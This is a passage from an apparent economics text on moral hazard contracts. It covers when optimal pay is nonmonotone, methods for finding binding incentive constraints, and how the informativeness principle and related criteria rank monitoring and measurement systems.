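One of their examples has exponentially distributed output with mean a between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent's utility from pay is 2√w, his cost of effort is 1 − (a − 1/2)², and the principal wants effort of 0.5. The marginal cost of effort is zero there, so a flat wage of 0.25 satisfies the local constraint. But under a flat wage the agent would choose effort of 0.1. The optimal contract is

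w(x) = [1/2 + r(x)/16]²,

where r(x) is the ratio term for a deviation to effort of about 0.146. Pay rises from 0.12 at zero output toward 0.32 at very high output. Expected pay is about 0.254, so deterring the distant deviation costs only 0.004 more than the flat wage.

However, reversals can still occur with a continuum of outcomes. In the three-outcome example, replace the worst outcome with output spread evenly between 0 and 1, the middle one with output between 1 and 2, and the best with output between 2 and 3. MLRP still holds. The interval containing the output is a sufficient statistic, so averaging within intervals turns any contract into a three-payment contract with the same incentives. If the original contract were nondecreasing in output, the averaged one would be too, and we already know that no nondecreasing three-payment contract implements the intended action.

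Slightly smoothing the jumps in the density does not change this conclusion. Letting effort vary continuously does not change it either, if intermediate efforts mix the outcome distributions and costs of neighbouring actions in the same proportions. With these changes, the example appears to meet all the assumptions of Ke and Ryan, which do not exclude a second binding deviation. Their conclusion is therefore safe only when a single lower deviation determines pay, as in their exponential example. In that example, a* is also the highest available effort, so the rearrangement argument gives the same result.

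The local constraint can also cause a reversal. Suppose the agent in the three-outcome example can adjust his effort slightly in either direction along the line from intended to high effort, at a marginal cost of 0.5 for the whole distance. The contract that deters low effort would make a little extra work attractive, so the local constraint has to keep the agent from working more than intended. The cheapest contract is the same as before, with μ = −11.34. Pay still falls from the middle outcome to the best one, even though only one distant deviation binds. To know whether her contract will be monotone, a principal should therefore check the sign of μ as well as the direction of the distant deviations.

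### Finding the deviations that bind

The pay condition is easy to use once the principal knows which deviations bind, but which ones bind depends on the contract she is trying to find. Mirrlees added no-jump constraints, each of which stops the agent from switching to a particular alternative action. Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, point out that no general method existed for generating these constraints and that there could be infinitely many.

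Under MLRP, one proposed method uses a single no-jump constraint, the hardest one to satisfy. For each action the principal might want, the method finds the best contract that deters each alternative, then picks the alternative that leaves her worst off. She then chooses the action with the highest resulting payoff. The method solves for the action and the contract together. If the action is fixed in advance, deterring one alternative may not be enough. In the three-outcome example, the hardest single deviation to deter is low effort. Deterring it alone costs 32.14, but the principal also has to deter high effort, which raises the cost to 33.60.

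Azevedo and Wolff add constraints one at a time. They first solve the relaxed problem, finding its multipliers by maximizing the dual. They then compute the agent's utility from other actions and find his best deviation. If it gains him more than a small tolerance, they add a constraint against that action, which adds a multiplier, and maximize the dual again, starting from the old multipliers. They repeat this until no deviation gains the agent more than the tolerance.

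The three-action example takes three rounds. It has no local constraint, so the principal starts with a flat wage of 25, under which the agent prefers low effort by 1 unit of utility. After she adds a constraint against low effort, expected pay is 32.14 and the agent prefers high effort by 0.26 units. After she adds a constraint against high effort, expected pay is 33.60 and no deviation helps him. The first two rounds leave out constraints, so their expected pay is never above the true minimum, and the principal has a lower bound even if she stops early.

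In the option-like example with normal output, the first constraint would be against effort of 0.25, which the agent preferred to the intended effort of 3. The ratio term for this deviation is −4.6 at output 1, 0.91 at output 2.5 and 0.99 at output 3.3. It therefore changes the contract mainly at low outputs, which are much more likely when the agent makes little effort. At high outputs, it raises the index by a nearly constant amount.

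In Azevedo and Wolff's benchmarks, their procedure finds the cheapest contract for a given action in about 3 to 14 milliseconds, compared with 230 to 240 milliseconds for the general-purpose solver described earlier. It is faster partly because it searches over only a few multipliers, and partly because the relaxed solution often passes the first check.

Finding the best action as well takes 93 to 356 milliseconds in problems with normal output. For comparison, Azevedo and Wolff cite a 2004 linear-programming method by Edward Simpson Prescott that took 51 minutes with 100 actions and 50 output levels. Some of the difference comes from better computers.

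If the list of actions is finite and each round is solved exactly, the procedure must stop, because every round adds a new action. It is not guaranteed to stop when effort is continuous, since adding a constraint against one action can shift the agent's best deviation to a nearby action, and this can in principle continue indefinitely. Azevedo and Wolff therefore keep the slower convex solver as a fallback. It is guaranteed to find the cheapest contract for the discretized problem, although the agent might still gain from an action between the grid points.

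## Deciding which measurements are worth having

A principal should pay no more for a measurement than the amount by which it lowers the minimum expected pay needed to get the agent to choose a*. Because she loses nothing by basing pay on the score alone, she can find this amount by comparing the score's distribution with and without the measurement.

### A cost formula

The comparison is easiest when u(w) = √w, the agent chooses between work and shirking, and the floor on pay does not bind. Let Ū be the agent's outside utility and c the cost of working. As in the four-outcome example, expected pay is the squared average of the agent's utility from pay, v, plus its variance. The average must be at least Ū + c and the variance at least c²/Var(r). The contract v = Ū + c + c·r/Var(r) attains both limits, so the lowest expected pay is

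(Ū + c)² + c²/Var(r).

The first term is what the principal would pay if she could observe effort. The second compensates the agent for bearing risk, and a measurement can reduce only this term. With continuous effort, the second term is c′(a*)²/Var(s).

In the four-outcome example, Var(r) is 13/30 and the cost is 9 + 30/13 ≈ 11.308. If the principal's records did not distinguish C from D, both would have their average score of 3/7. The variance would fall only slightly, to 3/7, and the cost would rise to 11.333. Distinguishing C from D is therefore worth about 0.026.

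Merging two outcomes with probabilities p and q lowers the variance by pq/(p + q) times the squared difference between their scores. A and B have the same score, so telling them apart is worth nothing. B and C have very different scores. If the principal could not tell B from C, the floor would bind after A and the cheapest contract would cost 14.08. Telling B from C is therefore worth about 2.77, more than a hundred times as much as telling C from D.

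### The informativeness principle

Suppose the principal has data x and considers adding a measurement y, which economists call a signal. The pair has score s(x, y). For each x, the average of s(x, y) over y under the intended action a* is the old score s(x), because summing f_a(x, y|a*) over y gives f_a(x|a*).

Holmström proved in 1979 that, when the first-order approach is valid, a signal y has value exactly when it is informative, meaning that x alone is not a sufficient statistic for the pair (x, y). If a* is fixed, the agent is strictly risk-averse and pay is above the floor, y has value exactly when s(x, y) differs from s(x) with positive probability.

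The averaging argument proves one direction. If y never changes the score, the principal does not need y, because she can average the agent's utility over it at no extra cost.

For the other direction, start with the cheapest contract based on x alone, which gives the agent utility v(x). At each x where y matters, the principal raises this utility slightly when y lifts the score above s(x) and cuts it slightly when y pulls the score below. She sizes the changes so that they average zero at each x. Write the adjustment as ε·d(x, y), where ε is small. It has three effects:

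- The agent's expected utility stays the same.
- His incentive rises by ε·E[d·s(x, y)], which is positive because d has the same sign as s(x, y) − s(x).
- The added risk raises expected pay by about ½ε²·E[h″(v)·d²].

The principal can now remove the surplus incentive by making pay vary less with x, which saves about μ·ε·E[d·s(x, y)]. The saving is proportional to ε, while the cost of the added risk is proportional to ε², so a small enough adjustment always lowers expected pay.

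Noise can therefore reduce a signal's value but never eliminate it. Suppose a supervisor forms a favourable impression of the agent half the time if he works and 40 percent of the time if he shirks, whatever the outcome. If the principal could use only this impression, she would have to pay 100 after a favourable one and nothing otherwise, at an expected cost of 50. Using the impression alongside the four outcomes lowers the cost from 11.308 to 11.038.

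To calculate this, note that the likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply, so

1 − r(x, y) = [1 − r(x)]·[1 − r(y)].

The supervisor's score is 0.2 or −0.2, with a variance of 0.04. The variance of the combined score is therefore (1 + 13/30)(1.04) − 1 ≈ 0.491.

The impression moves the combined score by 0.4 in either direction after A or B, but by only 0.1 after D. If the principal asked the supervisor only after A or B, which occur 30 percent of the time when the agent works, she would save 0.23 of the possible 0.27. Asking at random 30 percent of the time would save less than 0.09. Holmström observes that firms often investigate only after bad results, which suggests that the lower cost of investigating usually outweighs the lost information.

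A signal can also be valuable because it explains the outcome. In Holmström's repairman example, suppose the part the repairman maintains lasts a on average and a part outside his control lasts k on average. If the machine stops at time x, the score is x/a² − 1/a when his part broke and x/a² when the other part broke. Identifying the broken part multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + a/k. If the two parts last equally long on average, u(w) = √w and the floor does not bind, this information halves the cost of compensating him for risk.

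The principle assumes that the principal can write any contract. Holmström warns that an informative signal may not help if the principal considers only linear contracts, for example.

### When an insufficient summary is enough

A principal can always safely discard everything except a sufficient statistic, and she can sometimes discard more. In the earlier example with x ~ N(a, 1) and y ~ N(a²/2, 1), the score at a = 1 depends only on x + y. The principal therefore loses nothing in the relaxed problem by keeping only this sum, even though it is not sufficient for every action.

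Amershi and Hughes (1989) showed in *Multiple Signals, Statistical Sufficiency, and Pareto Orderings of Best Agency Contracts* that every insufficient summary does strictly worse than a sufficient one only if the optimal pay schedule is itself a sufficient statistic. A summary can reproduce the optimal contract only if it determines optimal pay. If pay is sufficient, any such summary must be sufficient too.

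Amershi and Hughes call this the exceptional case, because it can arise only if a single number is sufficient for the action. It still covers many well-known distributions. With normal or Poisson output, for example, the score is sufficient and can be inferred from any pay above the floor. If the floor binds over a range of scores, pay is the same for all of them, and the principal can merge those data without loss.

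### Comparing unrelated measurements

Holmström's principle compares a set of data with a larger set that contains it. A firm choosing between customer surveys and call recordings needs a different test, because neither contains the other. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found one that uses only the score's distribution under each system. Let S be the score from the first system and S′ the score from the second. The first system is at least as good if S is a mean-preserving spread of S′, meaning that S is distributed like S′ plus noise that averages zero at every value of S′.

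A short proof uses the averaging argument again. Take any contract v(S′) based on the second system. A principal who has the first system observes S, draws a value of S′ at random from its conditional distribution given S, and pays according to v(S′). The payments have the same distribution as before, so her expected cost and the agent's expected utility do not change. Nor does the incentive:

E[v(S′)·S] = E[v(S′)·E(S|S′)] = E[v(S′)·S′].

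The principal can then remove the lottery by giving the agent his average utility at each S, which cannot raise her cost. The proof still holds if pay has a floor. Holmström's comparison is a special case, because s(x) is the average of s(x, y) at each x.

For an agent with u(w) = √w and no binding floor, the variance of the score is enough to rank any two systems. For other agents, the ranking may depend on more than the variance. Suppose one system usually gives a score of 1/3 but gives −3 a tenth of the time, and another usually gives −1/3 but gives 3 a tenth of the time. Both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, so neither is a spread of the other. Let the agent have log utility, require at least the expected utility of a sure wage of 1, and need an incentive of 0.3. Under either system, the agent's utility from pay must then differ by 1 between the two scores. Expected pay is 1.035 under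 the first system and 1.060 under the second, so the principal here prefers the system with rare bad news to the one with rare good news.

*Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* extends Kim's criterion to such cases. Mean-preserving spreads can seldom rank two auditing policies, but a third-order comparison, which also accounts for skewness, often can. This comparison requires the third derivative of h, the payment needed for a given utility, to have the same sign everywhere. The derivative is positive for log utility and zero for √w.

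### Signals and the floor on pay

A floor changes which distinctions matter. If the agent's outside utility is so low that participation does not bind, and u(w) = √w with a floor of zero, the cheapest contract pays nothing at negative scores. The minimum cost becomes

c²/E[max(r, 0)²].

The following table shows expected pay in the four-outcome example for different agents when the principal merges two outcomes.

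| Agent | All outcomes distinct | C and D merged | B and C merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = √w, outside utility 2 | 11.31 | 11.33 | 14.08 |
| u = √w, outside utility 0 | 7.50 | 7.78 | 10.00 |
| Risk-neutral, outside utility 0 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

Telling C from D is worth about eleven times as much in the second row as in the first. In the third row, telling B from C is worth nothing, because the principal pays a risk-neutral agent only after D. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) shows more generally that when the agent is risk-neutral and pay has a floor but no cap, the comparison between measurements depends on how extreme the available evidence can be, regardless of how often it occurs.

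When outside utility is zero and u(w) = √w, the supervisor's impression is worth having only after C or D, where it lowers the cost from 7.5 to 7.01. After the bad outcomes, A and B, it leaves the score at −0.6 or −1.4, and pay stays at the floor either way.

Signals thus have no value at outcomes where pay would be at the floor regardless of the signal. Kim's criterion is then stricter than the principal needs. *Limited liability, the first-order approach, and the ranking of information systems* shows this in a model with two outcomes. When the floor binds after failure, only the score at success and the effect of effort on the chance of success matter.

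Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, study how a signal should change pay when there is a floor. One case is the option contract described earlier for log utility and normal output. Given a signal value z, let m be average output under the intended action, σ² its variance and s_z the signal's own score. If effort raises average output one for one, the wage formula becomes

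max{0, λ − w₀ + μ·[s_z + (x − m)/σ²]}.

The number of options, μ/σ², depends only on how precisely output measures effort. Industry news that shifts m should change the strike price but not the number of options. Chaigneau and colleagues contrast this with practice, where about 70 percent of large American firms grant executives equity whose quantity depends on a performance measure, usually an accounting one.

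### Signals about deviations that do not bind

The informativeness principle relies on the first-order approach. If the only binding deviation is a distant one, a signal can change the score at a* and still be worthless. Chaigneau and colleagues (2019) give the example of an employee who can run a promising project, neglect it, or spend the firm's money on an unpromising pet project. Records of time spent in the office reveal neglect. But if the employee is tempted by the pet project instead, they would be in the office anyway, and the firm would do better to audit the project itself.

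Even a signal that is informative about every deviation is not always worth having. In an example by Chaigneau and colleagues, working costs the agent 1, and he has two alternatives that cost nothing. Output is high with probability 1/2 if he works and 3/8 under either alternative. When output is high, the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if he works, but 0 is twice as likely as 1 under the first alternative and half as likely under the second.

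Paying more when the signal is 1 would deter the first alternative but make the second more tempting. Both constraints have the same Lagrange multiplier, so the two effects cancel and the principal ignores the signal. The random deviation f̄ from the previous section puts equal weight on the two alternatives here, and under f̄ the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The cancellation requires exact symmetry. With u(w) = √w and a floor of zero, the principal pays 64 after high output, at an expected cost of 32. If the first alternative cost the agent 0.01, the principal could cut pay to 62.7 when output is high and the signal is 1, saving about 0.32 in expectation. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, a signal informative about every deviation has value except for a set of parameters with measure zero, provided a flat wage would not suffice. If the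 signal is uninformative about even one deviation, it is worthless for a range of effort costs and probabilities. Near an exceptional case, though, the signal's value may be positive but too small to justify the expense.

Kim's criterion has the same limitation as Holmström's, since a wider spread in the score at a* need not help deter a distant deviation. Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, gives a ranking that does not need the first-order approach. Each contract that keeps the agent's utility from pay between two limits produces a list of the expected utility it gives him under each action. One measurement system ranks above another if its set of lists contains the other's.

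The principal can then use the first system to get the agent to do anything she could get him to do with the second. Chen proves that this inclusion is also equivalent to the first system costing the principal no more than the second for every target action, effort cost and attitude to risk on either side, as long as pay has a lower and an upper limit.

The condition amounts to applying Kim's test to every weighted combination of the likelihood ratios. Every combination matters because the weights on the deviations depend on the agent's costs, and the ranking has to hold for all agents.

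Chen's ranking covers more cases than David Blackwell's older one, which ranks one system above another only if adding noise to the better system can reproduce the other. Suppose an agent has three possible actions. One monitor identifies his action half the time and otherwise reports nothing. A second monitor always rules out one of the two actions he did not take, chosen at random. Adding noise to the first monitor's reports cannot reproduce the second's, because half the time the first gives no basis for ruling out any action. Yet for every contract based on the second monitor, some contract based on the first, with the same limits on utility, gives the agent the same expected utility from each action, so the first monitor is at least as good for writing contracts.

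### Buying data until the evidence is strong enough

So far the principal has chosen among given measurements. In the monitoring model of Georgiadis and Szentes, she decides how much data to collect as she goes. Each unit of monitoring time costs her 1. Since pay in the relaxed problem depends only on the score, choosing when to stop amounts to choosing a distribution of scores.

The score averages zero under a*, and its square grows by one per unit of time on average. The expected cost of watching therefore equals the variance of the final score. By a known result in probability theory, some stopping rule with this expected cost can produce any distribution with mean zero and finite variance. The principal's problem is then to minimize

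E[w(s) + s²]

subject to the floor on pay and the local incentive constraint.

With a price μ on incentives, each score contributes

s² + min over w of [w − μ·s·u(w)].

The second term is a minimum of straight lines, so it is concave in s. It reflects the benefit of a more spread-out score, as in Kim's criterion. The first term, the cost of data, is convex. Georgiadis and Szentes assume that the agent's utility from the wage formula's payment, ω(z) = u(L(z)), is strictly concave and that its slope falls to zero as z grows. At the solution, the sum of the two terms is then convex at low scores, concave in the middle and convex again at high ones. The principal minimizes the average of this sum, keeping the mean score at zero, by using the two scores where a straight line touches the curve from below, one negative and one positive.

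She therefore stops measuring when the score reaches either of two limits. She pays the floor at the lower limit and adds a fixed bonus at the upper one. This reason for using two pay levels does not require plentiful data. Log utility, constant absolute risk aversion and constant relative risk aversion above 1/2 all meet the condition.

With log utility, a wage floor of 1 and c′(a*) = 1, the best limits are about −0.54 and 2.87. The agent's wage is 8.9 with probability 0.16 and 1 otherwise.

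| Monitoring rule | Expected pay | Expected cost of watching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at either limit | 2.26 | 1.56 | 3.82 |
| Watch for the best fixed time | 2.75 | 1.98 | 4.73 |

Under the fixed rule, the score has a normal distribution and pay varies continuously above the floor. The flexible rule is cheaper because the principal stops measuring early when the evidence turns slightly bad. She would pay the floor anyway, so more evidence of low effort is of little use.

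In simulations by Georgiadis and Szentes, the principal monitors less and pays a larger bonus more often when data are more expensive. If she starts with some free data, she buys more only when the score from those data falls in a middle range.

Larger deviations again need a separate check. Georgiadis and Szentes show that the first-order approach is valid if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough. In one simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.7 and marginal cost a^κ, κ ≥ 5 was enough for any target effort up to 1.

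### Paying for finer categories

A firm may already have the data but find it costly to process them. Li and Yang (2020), in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, give the example of call centres, where software sorts recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", and the firm chooses the ratings. The cost of sorting depends only on how likely each rating is, and splitting a rating into finer ones always raises the cost. Both the number of ratings and the entropy of the rating meet these conditions as measures of cost.

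Li and Yang prove that when there are two possible actions and pay cannot fall below zero, each category in the best contract covers an interval of scores, and pay strictly rises from one category to the next. If two categories had the same average score, merging them would reduce processing costs without weakening incentives. If a category contained high and low scores but not those in between, the firm could swap equally likely pieces of data between categories. This would move more high scores into higher-paying categories without changing the processing cost.

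Li and Yang solve a case with u(w) = √w and a score spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2. From their cut points, expected pay with N categories works out to

c²·[24 + 6/(N(N − 1))].

Two categories cost 27c², three cost 25c², and no number of categories can bring the cost below 24c². If c = 1 and each extra category costs 1 to process, the firm should use three, because the third category saves 2 and any further categories would save at most 1 in total. With two categories, the firm pays a bonus only for scores above 1/6, so the lower category includes some mildly good evidence as well as all the bad evidence.

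The two models give different results because they have different costs. In Georgiadis and Szentes's model, extreme scores are expensive whether or not the principal distinguishes among them, and two scores are enough. In Li and Yang's model, the firm already has the extreme scores and pays only to separate them, so the best number of ratings rises as processing gets cheaper.

Li and Yang also find that judging two workers together is cheaper for a firm than judging them separately when the processing cost depends on the number of categories and is high enough. This holds even if their work and their luck are unrelated. Rating them separately takes at least four categories, one for each combination of results, while a single team target or a contest takes only two.
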